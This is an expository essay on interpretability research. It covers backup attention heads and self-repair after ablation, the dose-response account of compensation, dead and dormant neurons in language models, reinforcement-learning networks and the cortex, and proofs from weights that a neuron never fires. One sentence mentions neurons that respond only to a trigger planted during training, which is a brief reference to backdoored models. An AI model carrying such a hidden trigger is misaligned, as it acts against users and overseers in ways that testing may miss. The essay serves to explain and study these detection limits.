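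Suppose the parts of a model together add 20 in the direction of the right token, and the model divides this total by 2, which gives a score of 10. One head supplies 1 of the 20, so its direct contribution to the score is 0.5. Removing the head leaves 19, which would give a score of 9.5 if the divisor stayed at 2. But if the divisor falls by 2%, to 1.96, the score is 19 / 1.96 ≈ 9.69, so the smaller divisor restores about 0.19 of the lost 0.5.

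Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation restores 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. In Pythia-160M, a small model in which only normalisation follows the last-layer heads, zeroing one of these heads could raise the score of the right token even when the head had been supporting that token. The score rose because of how the model rescales its output, not because another part took over the head's job.

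They also traced some of the repair to individual neurons that act as erasers. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in its last layer, yet on the tokens where one particular head contributed most, a single neuron often repaired at least a tenth of that contribution. That neuron usually differed from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

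Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers also move names on ordinary text when nothing is ablated, so these heads affect the intact model even though they do little on sentences about Mary and John. They suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. Without that head, the signal would be missing and a later head would do the job instead. But some common types of head don't seem to have replacements, so this can't be how every part of the model works.

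### Conditional co-ablation

If a head matters only after other heads are gone, the obvious way to find it is to remove those heads first. Gong and colleagues turned this into a score for each remaining head, called conditional co-ablation:

score = (effect of removing the head once the main heads are gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

They measure an effect by how much the removal changes the scores of all possible next tokens, giving more weight to tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability. The subtraction matters because a head that is important both before and after the other heads are removed is not a backup.

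In the four-neuron network, if h1 is the main part, h2 gets a positive score and the disconnected h4 gets zero. An eraser gets a negative score because its effect shrinks when the main head is removed. The method therefore finds backups but misses much of the compensation that comes from erasers having less effect.

This score takes little compute because it uses one chosen set of missing parts, whereas Shapley values average over many combinations. Scoring the 141 heads other than the name movers took 283 runs over the test sentences. But the researcher has to know the main heads beforehand, and single ablations won't identify them if they have perfect substitutes, as h1 does.

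### Why tests of the intact model can miss a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are indistinguishable from idle parts on any measure that examines one part at a time in the intact model. A simplified version of their example is a network with the output

y = q + (1 − q)·b + 0·n

where q is 1 while the main heads work and 0 once somebody removes them. The other two parts, b and n, both output 1, and removing either of them sets its output to zero.

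| | b | n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The part's own output | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of changing it slightly, main heads working | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing it, main heads working | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing it, main heads gone | 1 | 0 |

When q = 1, b is multiplied by zero, as n always is. The first three rows are therefore identical, and so is any score calculated from them, so more precise measurements wouldn't help tell b from n. When q = 0, b supplies the whole output and n still supplies nothing.

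The proof shows only that such networks can exist. Real backups may be less well hidden, since the eight in GPT-2-small already contributed 0.57 to the margin in the intact model. The proof also covers only a part's own output, the effect of small changes in it, and the effect of removing it. The formula itself shows that b is connected and n is not, and an input on which q happened to be 0 would reveal the difference without any ablation.

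### How well the method finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested several ways of ranking the heads in GPT-2-small. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head, which would be 0.5 for a random ranking.

| How the heads are ranked | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Effect of removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
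| Best gradient-based estimate on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing each head once the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation, with normalisation held fixed | 0.983 |
| Conditional co-ablation, with three wrong heads removed first | about 0.40 |

The last row gives the most useful control. Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in how much removing them harmed performance and changed the output, and in how deep in the network they were. Removing these sets didn't reveal the backups, so the method isn't just picking out heads that become important after any damage. The result with normalisation held fixed shows that rescaling didn't create the pattern either.

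The ranking was less accurate at the top than a probability of 0.941 suggests, with only four known backups among the first eight heads. The comparison also favours methods that remove the name movers, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups that way. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing anything, by picking heads that looked like name movers but contributed little. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list and single ablation scored 0.444. However, single ablation was almost certain to rank these heads low because they were chosen for contributing little.

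Two other measures found the original eight backups without removing any heads. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name gave 0.96, and ranking them by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers gave 0.93. These backups were therefore easier to find than the single-ablation scores suggest. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the first measure uses knowledge of what name movers do and the second compares heads with each other.

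To test whether the backups cause the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the outputs of the eight backups at their values from the intact model, so that the backups couldn't respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.57. If nothing else had changed, it should have fallen by about 1.11, the amount the backups had gained, so other parts of the model probably compensated for this too.

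The evidence from other tasks is weaker. In twelve tests covering four kinds of heads, a head's score usually rose with the amount of repair it caused, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### The rival account: every ablation is a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the parts that compensate for an ablated part already respond to it in the intact model, often by counteracting it, rather than switching on when it fails. Ablation removes what they were counteracting.

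A single ablation can't distinguish the two accounts, because it only compares the network with the part and without it. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in one detail, and asked the models to judge them. In each model, one or two neurons, which they called the core, carried more than half of the total effect on the judgment.

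They then set the core's output to various values, which they called doses. Suppose a core neuron outputs 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. A dose of +1 leaves it at 6. A dose of 0 sets it to 4, halfway between, where it no longer indicates either verdict. A dose of −1 sets it to 2, its value for the opposite verdict. Zero ablation, which sets the neuron to 0, is a dose of −2. It would push the neuron well past its value for a false statement, when the researcher had meant only to remove its information.

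For a later part of the network, Ahmad and colleagues propose the rule

E = own + γλ

where λ is the dose and E is how much the later part adds to the margin for the right verdict. The term "own" covers what the part contributes on the basis of information from elsewhere. The number γ is how strongly it responds to the core. If γ is negative, the part contributes more as the core's signal gets weaker, and they call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, they call it a relay.

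One counterweight is neuron 7,088 in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B. On true statements its "own" term is −0.332 and its γ is −0.727, so the rule gives:

| Dose given to the core | Contribution of the later neuron |
| --- | --- |
| +1 (intact) | −0.332 − 0.727 = −1.059 |
| 0 (no signal) | −0.332 |
| −1 (opposite signal) | −0.332 + 0.727 = +0.395 |

In the intact model, the neuron lowers the margin for the right verdict by about 1.06. Neutralising the core reduces this effect to 0.33, although the neuron follows the same rule in both states. A researcher who saw only these two states might mistake the 0.73 rise in the neuron's contribution for compensation for the neutralised core.

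Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later parts, some of them single neurons and others fixed patterns in the output of a head or a block of neurons. Of these, 68 responded reliably to the dose, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. They chose parts whose weights are tied to words such as "true" and "false", so the share of counterweights may differ in the rest of the network.

They fitted each line to the results at doses +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the results at +0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of the part's range. This is good evidence that the response changes smoothly, with no sudden switch, but weaker evidence that it follows a straight line, because a slight curve fitted the same results better. At doses beyond −1, the response levelled off and the lines no longer predicted it.

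Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The difference may come from the kind of intervention, because replacing a neuron's value with another value it normally takes doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

### Which account fits the name movers?

Ahmad and colleagues also applied their rule to the heads that handle Mary and John, using two of the three name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the rule, all with a negative γ. The negative name mover 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10) had by far the strongest γ, at −0.886, and the next strongest was −0.127. This fits the table of direct contributions, in which heads other than the eight backups supplied half of the compensation. A head that lowers a name's score because the name movers have raised it would lower it less once the name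 movers are removed.

The evidence is less clear for the backup heads themselves. When Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in two name movers, two of the backups, 10.1 and 10.6, didn't respond measurably. But Gong and colleagues use 10.6 as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed three name movers entirely. The disagreement could come from the different interventions or from the different ways the two groups measured a head's contribution.

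A head can also have a negative γ and still contribute to the right answer. With an "own" term of 0.2 and a γ of −0.13, a head would contribute 0.07 in the intact model and 0.2 once the signal was gone. It would support the right name in both cases, but less strongly while the name movers were working. In practice, such a head is hard to distinguish from a backup that is already partly active.

Gong and colleagues' own results support a gradual response. When they weakened the name movers by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the size of the backups' output rose by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%. The increase is almost linear, with no threshold at which the backups switch on. Most likely, some heads can do the name movers' job, others oppose it, and both kinds respond gradually to how much of the job is already done.

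### When to call a part idle

A fully dormant backup head has no effect while the heads it backs up are intact, so calling it idle is wrong only if "idle" means that it would do nothing even if those heads were removed. Detecting that mistake requires joint ablation, which removes the backup together with the other heads, or some other way of finding out what the backup could do.

On the dose account, a part can have no net effect in the intact model because two influences cancel. If its "own" term is 0.3 and its γ is −0.3, it contributes zero at a dose of +1. The part still responds to the core, and halving the dose would raise its contribution to 0.15. A researcher could therefore detect it by weakening the signal slightly, without removing anything.

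The dose account also affects how to judge the part removed first, since a small loss may be due to an eraser rather than a backup.

### A search that found no backup

Some circuits seem to have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studied how four models predict whether a sentence will continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" suggests a person, while "The bridge was flooded by the" suggests something like a storm. In each model, the study found a set of connections that restored at least 85% of this preference when the rest of the network's signals were replaced with those from the contrasting sentence. The set contained less than 2% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and about 7 to 13% in the other models.

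Removing only the 20 highest-ranked connections left between 1% and 6% of the preference. Removing other sets of 20 important connections always left more than half. Punzo and colleagues then removed the whole circuit and searched the rest of the network again. The best replacement they found restored less than 0.1% of the preference. When they removed only the 20 highest-ranked connections and searched again, the best replacement restored about 6% at most.

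This is good evidence against a compact backup, and the search took place in a damaged network, where a dormant backup should be easier to find. Punzo and colleagues note that a backup could still exist if it is spread over many connections, or if only a different test would reveal it. They removed a connection by giving it the signal from the contrasting sentence (a dose of −1). Some of the damage may therefore come from misleading information, which a backup would have to overcome while also replacing what was lost.

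Whether a backup can take over also depends on where in the network the removal happens. Some of the most important connections carry information about the verb into the first block of neurons, and most later parts that could act as a backup probably depend on the same information. Cutting one of these connections would then disable the backup along with the main circuit. The name movers are near the end of their circuit, so removing them leaves the information about Mary and John available to other heads.

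## Silent neurons in the cortex and in trained networks

Removing one head at a time from GPT-2-small barely revealed the backup name movers, but comparing the heads' activity with that of the name movers did. Recording activity is the main alternative to removing parts. Researchers can also use it to test the version of the ten-percent claim that lesions do not rule out, in which the idle cells are scattered among the working ones.

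For decades, physiologists have used fine electrodes to record from single neurons in the brain. The argument from these recordings is that if nine neurons in ten did nothing, the electrodes would have passed through many unused cells, and physiologists would have noticed.

### What an electrode misses

The weakness of this argument is that an electrode placed outside a neuron detects the neuron only when it fires. Suppose an electrode passes within range of 100 neurons, 90 of which never fire. The recording shows 10 neurons, all active. It would look the same if the other 90 weren't there, so physiologists could record for years without noticing them.

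Neuroscientists sometimes call silent neurons dark neurons, by analogy with dark matter. Other recording methods, such as calcium imaging, suggest that many neurons fire rarely or only in response to very specific stimuli. In calcium imaging, neurons carry a protein that glows more brightly when they fire. Even quiet cells glow faintly, so researchers can count the cells that show no activity during an experiment.

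In a 2019 paper, Saak Ovsepian argued that most neurons in the intact brain are "permanently silent". His evidence included the finding that fewer than 10% of neurons in a rat's primary auditory cortex fire in response to sounds. He suggested that the silent cells are remnants of circuits our ancestors used, and that inhibition from other neurons now keeps them quiet.

In *Silent Neurons*, the blogger Neuroskeptic objects that these experiments used very narrow sets of stimuli. A cell that is silent for every sound in an experiment might fire for another, and no experiment has tested every sound a rat can hear. Neuroskeptic puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a cell never fires.

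All the cells can also be used even if only a small share are active at any one time. Suppose each stimulus activates a random 2% of the cells. After ten stimuli, 0.98¹⁰ or about 82% of the cells have never fired. After 100 stimuli, 13% have never fired, and after 300, 0.2%. In real experiments, cells would stay silent for longer because the stimuli resemble one another and keep activating the same cells.

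The recordings therefore don't support Ovsepian's claim, but they are weaker evidence against the scattered version of the ten-percent claim than people often suppose. Experiments on the quiet cells themselves provide better evidence against it.

### Cells with no obvious response

Insanally, Carcea and colleagues trained 15 rats to poke their noses into a port when they heard one tone and to ignore six others (*Spike-timing-dependent ensemble encoding by non-classically responsive cortical neurons*, 2019). They recorded 103 neurons in the auditory cortex and 74 in a frontal area. In 107 of the 177, or 60%, average firing neither changed after the tone nor ramped up towards the response. Many researchers would have left these cells out of the analysis.

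Insanally and colleagues looked instead at the gaps between successive spikes. Two kinds of trial can have the same average firing rate but a different mix of short and long gaps. For each cell, they estimated how often each gap length occurred when the rat heard the target tone and when it heard another tone. For a new trial, they started with a 50% probability that the tone was the target and updated it after every gap.

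Suppose, with made-up numbers, that gaps of about 70 milliseconds are 1.2 times as common on target trials as on other trials. One such gap raises the probability of the target from 50% to 1.2/2.2, or 55%. Three in a row raise it to 1.2³/(1.2³ + 1), or 63%. In one real trial, a single cell's gaps brought the probability to 61%.

Many of the cells without an obvious response carried information about the tone or the rat's choice. In the frontal area, groups of these cells also coordinated their timing on correct trials but not on errors. A press release from NYU Langone, the team's institution, describes the cells as among the least active and suggests that they may do much of the hard work. The paper doesn't establish either point. The team selected cells whose average firing didn't change with the task, and such cells can fire often.

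The paper also doesn't show that the rats used this information. The rats did worse when the experimenters inactivated either brain area with a drug, but the drug affected every kind of cell there. Information can be present where the brain doesn't need it. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of macaques that found plenty of task information in regions with no causal role in the task.

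Some of these cells may matter more while an animal is still learning. *Dynamic gating of perceptual flexibility by non-classically responsive cortical neurons* reports that mice preferentially recruit them during learning. A study of fully trained animals could miss this role.

### Making silent cells fire

Gauld, Packer and colleagues (2024), in *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited*, tested cause and effect more directly. Mice felt vibrations on the whiskers on both sides and licked one of two spouts to report which side's vibration was stronger. Calcium imaging of the whisker area showed that about 72% of the neurons had no significant preference for either side and no reliable response on average. The researchers call these cells non-coding, but note that they could respond to something the task didn't include.

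The experimenters had also made the neurons sensitive to light, so they could make chosen cells fire with a laser. They set the two vibrations so that the mice found it hard to tell which was stronger. In each session they targeted two groups of 30 neurons, and about 19 in each group responded to the light.

On average, the light made no difference to the mice's choices. They chose the side that the stimulated area mainly serves on 56% of trials without the light and on 56% or 58% with it, depending on the group. But the more cells the light activated, the more the mice favoured that side (a correlation of 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation). Most of the activated cells were non-coding, and their number predicted the shift in the mice's choices.

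The number of activated cells that did respond to the whiskers had no clear effect. The light activated few of these cells, so this is only weak evidence that they matter less.

The experiment also suggests why the non-coding cells are usually quiet. The laser affected them less when the whiskers were moving, probably because neighbouring inhibitory cells suppress them. Gauld told Medical Xpress that the silent cells may matter a lot for perception, "but only if they are un-silenced first" (Fadelli, 2024, *'Silent' neurons in the sensory cortex can be recruited*).

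These cells can clearly influence the mouse's decision, unlike the disconnected neuron h4. But, as with Penfield's electrical stimulation, the effect of forcing cells to fire doesn't show what they normally do. The mice may be sensitive to any extra firing. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* found that activating only tens of cortical neurons can drive a mouse's behaviour.

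Removing the silent cells wouldn't show whether they do anything either, because silencing a cell that doesn't fire during a task changes nothing on that task. Researchers would need to find a situation in which the cells fire naturally, and silence them in that situation.

### How an artificial neuron goes silent

Researchers can record every neuron in a trained network on any input, so they don't overlook neurons that are quiet, but they still have to choose which inputs to use.

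A ReLU neuron can go silent during training. Suppose it computes ReLU(x + b), where x is always between 0 and 1 and b starts at 0. If one overly large training step changes b to −2, the sum is −1 or lower on every input, so the output is always zero. The neuron then receives no gradient, because ReLU has zero slope for negative inputs, and it stays silent unless something else changes, such as the earlier layers that supply x.

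One neuron in a trained network can also keep another silent. Suppose a neuron's output is s = ReLU(3 − 2g), where g is the output of a second neuron and is always 2 on the test data. Then s is ReLU(−1), which is zero. Removing the second neuron sets g to 0 and raises s to 3. Like the mouse cells that inhibition keeps quiet, the first neuron has no effect in the intact network but could have one after damage elsewhere.

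If a neuron outputs zero on every test input, ablating it on the same inputs adds no information. Its mean and its value on any other test input are also zero, so zero, mean and resample ablation all replace zero with zero and cannot change the network's output.

### Dead neurons in language models

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for dead neurons in OPT, a family of Meta models that use ReLU. They tested the models on more than 20 million tokens, including text from Wikipedia, Reddit, computer code, court documents, medical abstracts and European Parliament records. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on this data.

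Nearly all the dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models generally had more of them. The 350-million-weight model had none. It normalises after each block instead of before it, so a small design choice can greatly change how many neurons look dead.

Voita and colleagues suggest that the silent neurons may be unable to fire at all, or may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the data. The neurons that did fire make the second explanation plausible. In the 66B model, 5,351 of them were token detectors, which fire on a few particular tokens and almost nothing else. One detects "weather" with and without a capital letter, and would have looked dead if the word had not appeared in the test data.

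The detectors also affect the residual stream. Over 80% of them push the model's output away from the word they just detected, perhaps because a word rarely follows itself. Other neurons fire only at the first few positions of a text, whatever its subject, and would look dead in a test that used only the middles of documents.

Nobody knows what share of the dead neurons detect rarer patterns. More recordings of a silent neuron can only lower the upper limit on its firing rate, so a researcher would have to reason from its weights to prove that it can never fire.

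### How rare could the activations be?

How much smaller is easy to calculate. Suppose a neuron fires on a random input with probability p. The probability that it stays silent on n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with silence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a neuron never fires on n inputs, we can say with 95% confidence that it fires on less than about 3/n of all inputs. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3.0.

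For a large model, even a tiny rate allows many activations. OPT's training data had about 180 billion tokens, so a neuron at the limit could have fired this often during training:

| Inputs on which the neuron was silent | Highest likely rate | Activations in 180 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 540 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 540,000 |
| 20 million | 1.5 in 10 million | 27,000 |

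A neuron that was silent on 20 million tokens could thus have had thousands of opportunities to learn a rare pattern.

The last row is too optimistic because tokens from the same document aren't independent. If the 20 million tokens came from 20,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, a neuron that responds only to one unusual subject had 20,000 chances to fire, not 20 million. The limit is then 3 in 20,000 documents, or about one in 6,700.

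The confidence level also applies to one neuron at a time. Among 100,000 neurons that each fire at exactly the limiting rate, about 5,000 would stay silent by chance. A limit that covers all N neurons at once uses the natural logarithm of 20N instead of the 3. For 100,000 neurons this is about 14.5, so the limit is nearly five times as high.

Most importantly, the bound holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the test data. Testing h3 from the four-neuron network on a billion random numbers between 0 and 10 would lower the bound to three in a billion, but h3 fires on every number above 100. Researchers have also found neurons that are quiet on ordinary data but respond to a trigger planted during training.

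### Dormant neurons in networks that learn games

Many newer models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, so their neurons rarely output exactly zero. Researchers then have to choose a threshold below which a neuron counts as silent.

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare each neuron with the rest of its layer:

score = (the neuron's average output, ignoring signs) / (the same average over the whole layer)

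If four neurons have average outputs of 8, 6, 1.9 and 0.1, the layer's average is 4, and dividing each output by that average gives scores of 2, 1.5, 0.475 and 0.025. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold. Sokar and colleagues used a threshold of 0 to study dormancy, which counts only completely silent neurons, and mostly used 0.1 when they tried to fix it.

"The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning" studied networks that learn Atari games by trial and error, with the game's score as the reward. The share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training, probably because these networks learn from their own estimates of future reward, so their training targets keep changing. When the experimenters trained an image classifier with fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell over time, but when they shuffled the labels during training, it jumped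 at each shuffle. The percentages from game-playing networks therefore may not apply to networks with fixed training targets.

The experimenters then deleted neurons during training as they became dormant, and the networks played as well as before. Deleting a neuron that outputs zero has no immediate effect, but training continued afterwards, so the experiment also showed that the networks' performance didn't depend on those neurons becoming active again.

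In another experiment, Sokar and colleagues recycled dormant neurons instead of deleting them, giving them new random incoming weights and setting their outgoing weights to zero. Each recycled neuron was then like h4, active but disconnected, and further training could connect it. Average performance across 17 games improved, which suggests that the networks were not simply too large. A network with many dormant neurons was also worse than a freshly initialised one at learning from a better player.

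The dormant neurons were therefore doing nothing useful, but the network would have benefited from working neurons in their place. The ten-percent claim about the brain similarly implies that idle neurons are capacity that could be put to use, which is roughly true of this network.

### Attention heads that have nothing to do

An attention head has no simple way to switch off. At each position, it produces a weighted average of vectors, called value vectors, from the current and earlier tokens. The weights must add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no token has useful information.

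Many heads solve this by attending to the first token, whose value vector is often very small. Researchers call a token that attracts this attention an attention sink. Suppose a head puts 97% of its attention on a first token with a value vector of length 0.1, and the other 3% on tokens with value vectors of length 10. Its output has a length of at most 0.97 × 0.1 + 0.03 × 10 ≈ 0.4. If it attended fully to one of the other tokens, the length would be 10.

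*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) shows, in a transformer with a single head, that a head can affect some predictions and not others. Each character in the training text usually depended only on the one before it, but every "t", "e" or space was followed by a copy of the character that preceded it. The head attended to the start of the text except at these three characters, where it fetched the character to copy. Zeroing the head ruined the copying but had no effect on the other predictions, so a test on only those predictions would have made the head look useless.

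Head 25 of layer 16 in Llama-2-7B behaves similarly. It mostly attends to the first token on Wikipedia text, but not on computer code from GitHub. Zeroing this head made the model much worse at predicting code but hardly affected its predictions on Wikipedia text.

### How many heads are inactive?

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of scoring how inactive an attention head is, in 14 models. Some scores used the attention weights, and others used the size of the value vectors or of the head's output. For each question in the MMLU benchmark, the researchers zeroed the heads that a score marked as inactive. They raised the threshold to see how many heads they could remove before accuracy fell by more than 1%.

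On average, about 12% of the heads could be zeroed, with a range from about 6% in one Qwen model to 21% in one version of OLMo-2. The most reliable score was the average size of a head's output compared with the other heads in its layer. Attention to the first token was less reliable and identified less than 5% of heads on average.

The experimenters chose the heads separately for each input, so the result doesn't mean that 12% of the heads are useless. A head could be inactive on a history question and essential on a chemistry question. The threshold for calling a head inactive could also be high. Marking 15% of the heads in one OLMo-2 model as inactive on MMLU required a threshold of 0.457, so a head could count as inactive with nearly half the average output of its layer.

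In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that attention-sink heads are mostly dumping grounds for attention that the model doesn't need elsewhere. They scored each head by its average attention to the token that marks the beginning of a text. Zeroing any one of the high-scoring heads barely changed accuracy on MMLU in three models.

They then removed high-scoring heads together, at a pruning ratio of 12.5%, and tried other tests:

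| Test | Gemma-3-4B, intact | Gemma-3-4B, pruned | Qwen3-4B, intact | Qwen3-4B, pruned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of eight multiple-choice tests | 64.8% | 64.1% | 64.9% | 64.3% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 39.2% | 26.3% | 86.1% | 31.7% |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 34.8% | 34.1% | 75.0% | 54.3% |
| Trivia questions | 60.5% | 58.8% | 44.2% | 37.6% |

Removing the heads barely changed either model's score on multiple-choice questions, but Qwen3-4B lost nearly two-thirds of its score on maths problems. The larger Gemma-3-12B kept 93% of its maths score. Two rival pruning methods did even more harm to maths, which suggests that attention to the first token is a useful guide for choosing what to delete, though it isn't good evidence that the deleted heads did nothing.

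Other work suggests that sink heads differ in how much they contribute to performance. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) cites an estimate that over 70% of heads show sink behaviour at the first token, far more than anyone has removed without hurting performance. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) removed heads one at a time from models that handle several kinds of media. Some removals improved performance and others reduced it, even when the heads had similarly high sink scores.

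In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), many of the heads with the largest ablation effects were attention sinks, especially early in training. The experimenters excluded them to focus on heads that were easier to interpret. That is reasonable for explaining a particular skill, but a reader who saw only the remaining heads could easily think that sinks don't matter.

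A sink head can matter because later layers may depend on its output, even if that output is small or nearly constant. The first token can also be important. Sok and colleagues cite evidence that models trained with a special starting token can perform substantially worse without it.

### High activity with little effect

All these scores are based on the assumption that a part with a small output contributes little. Fakhar and colleagues tested this assumption in a network of 36 neurons that predicts the next values of a chaotic signal. They calculated each neuron's Shapley value at each moment, so that the neurons' contributions added up to the network's output at that moment.

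Neuron 32 was almost silent, with an output between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet it made a large contribution. The activity of another neuron, which had the smallest weight to the output layer, varied widely, but its contribution varied much less.

A nearly silent neuron can matter partly because of its outgoing weights. For example, a hypothetical neuron that outputs 0.005 through a weight of 1,000 adds 5 to the result, while one that outputs 0.9 through a weight of 0.01 adds only 0.009. Ranking these neurons by activity would put them in the wrong order. Sokar and colleagues' score has the same weakness at any threshold above zero, because it ignores outgoing weights.

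Later steps can also change a neuron's contribution in ways that depend on the other neurons. Suppose two neurons output 1 and 3, and the next step adds these outputs and applies tanh, a function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

| Neurons present | Sum | Output after tanh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| first | 1 | 0.762 |
| second | 3 | 0.995 |
| both | 4 | 0.999 |

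The first neuron adds 0.762 if it joins first and only 0.004 if it joins second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0.38. The second neuron's is 0.62. The second neuron is three times as active as the first but gets only 1.6 times as much credit. Removing the first neuron from the intact network would lower the output by less than half a percent.

Neuron 32's large Shapley value could likewise come mostly from networks in which other neurons are missing. But a nearly silent neuron with a large weight can matter in an intact network, and recording only its activity would not reveal this.

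## What reading the weights can prove

A trained network is a file of numbers, so anyone with a copy can look up the outgoing weights of a nearly silent neuron, which nobody can do for a brain. With the weights, a researcher can sometimes prove that a part has no effect even on untested inputs, which ablations and recordings alone cannot do.

### How access to a network differs from access to a brain

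In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah lists reasons why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. He can record every neuron in a network on millions of inputs, without noise, and return to the same neurons later. A neuroscientist can record only some of an animal's neurons, the electrodes can't stay in indefinitely, and the neurons change over time. Many researchers can also study identical copies of one network, whereas two neuroscience laboratories rarely study the same brain. For example, researchers with copies of InceptionV1, an image classifier, can all check that a particular neuron in it detects cars.

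Being able to read the weights matters even more. Neuroscientists are trying to map which neurons connect to which, but Olah points out that such a map wouldn't show how strong the connections are, or whether they excite or inhibit. An artificial network's file contains all of this. Some networks also have relatively few distinct neurons. InceptionV1 applies copies of the same neuron all over the image, so its early layers have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million in the first visual area of the human cortex.

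Ablations are also easier to interpret than brain lesions, because a researcher can run ablated and intact copies of the network on the same input, and frozen weights don't regrow or reorganise.

### Neurons that provably do nothing

A neuron can influence the rest of a network only through its outgoing weights. If they are all zero, as for h4 in the four-neuron network, the neuron can't affect the network's output on any input. This remains true after other parts are deleted, because deleting them doesn't change these weights. The proof holds only while the weights stay frozen.

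Incoming weights can also be enough for a proof. Take a neuron that computes

ReLU(0.5a − 0.3b − 1)

where a and b both lie between 0 and 1. The sum inside the ReLU is largest when a is as high as possible and b as low as possible, which gives 0.5 · 1 − 0.3 · 0 − 1 = −0.5. The sum is therefore always negative, and the neuron is dead on the whole domain. A test on a million random pairs would have shown only that it probably fires on less than about three pairs in a million.

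The same method works for any number of inputs. The sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its maximum and every input with a negative weight is at its minimum. If that sum is zero or less, the neuron never fires.

Whether the neuron stays dead after other damage depends on where a and b come from. If they are the brightness of two pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, damage elsewhere in the network can't change them. But suppose a is the output of an earlier neuron and stays below 1 only because a third neuron inhibits that neuron. Removing the third neuron might raise a to 5, and with b at 0 the sum would be 1.5. A proof that covers such damage has to use the range a can take afterward.

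This method never wrongly calls a neuron dead, but in deeper layers it can miss dead neurons. Suppose two neurons p and q both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third computes ReLU(p − q − 0.5). Since p always equals q, the sum is always −0.5 and the third neuron is dead. But the method uses only the separate ranges of p and q, so it has to allow for p = 1 and q = 0, which would give +0.5, and it can't prove that the neuron is dead.

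### A limit that holds for every text

The numbers in a transformer's residual stream have no obvious maximum, so it may seem impossible to set a range for a neuron's inputs. Normalisation provides one. Before a block of neurons receives the residual stream, layer normalisation takes its d numbers, subtracts their mean m, and divides by a measure of their spread:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − m) / √(Var + ε)

Here Var is the average squared distance from the mean, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For example, (1, 1, 3, 3) has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. If we ignore ε, both this vector and (100, 100, 300, 300) become (−1, −1, 1, 1).

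The squared distances from the mean add up to d · Var. After the division, the squares of the new numbers therefore add up to

d · Var / (Var + ε) ≤ d

so the vector z has a length of at most √d, whatever the text.

The model then multiplies each zᵢ by a learned number γᵢ and adds another, βᵢ. If a neuron has weights wᵢ and bias b, the sum inside its ReLU is

Σ wᵢ(γᵢzᵢ + βᵢ) + b = v · z + B

where v contains the scaled weights vᵢ = wᵢγᵢ, and B = b + Σ wᵢβᵢ is the total bias. The product v · z can never exceed the length of v times the length of z (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

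sum ≤ √d · ‖v‖ + B

Suppose d is 768, as in GPT-2-small, so √d is about 27.7. If a ReLU neuron's scaled weights have a length of 0.1 and its total bias is −3, the input to its ReLU is at most 0.1 × 27.7 − 3 = −0.23, so the neuron is dead on every possible text. Damage to earlier parts of the network can't revive it, because the normalised vector still has a length of at most √d. The neuron is therefore functionless in the strongest sense, unless someone changes the normalisation itself.

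If the scaled weights have a length of 0.2 instead, the limit is 5.54 − 3 = 2.54, which proves nothing. The sum would reach that limit only if z pointed in the same direction as v, and the network may never produce such a vector. Subtracting the average of v from each of its entries first can tighten the limit slightly. This doesn't change v · z, because the entries of z add up to zero, but it can make v shorter.

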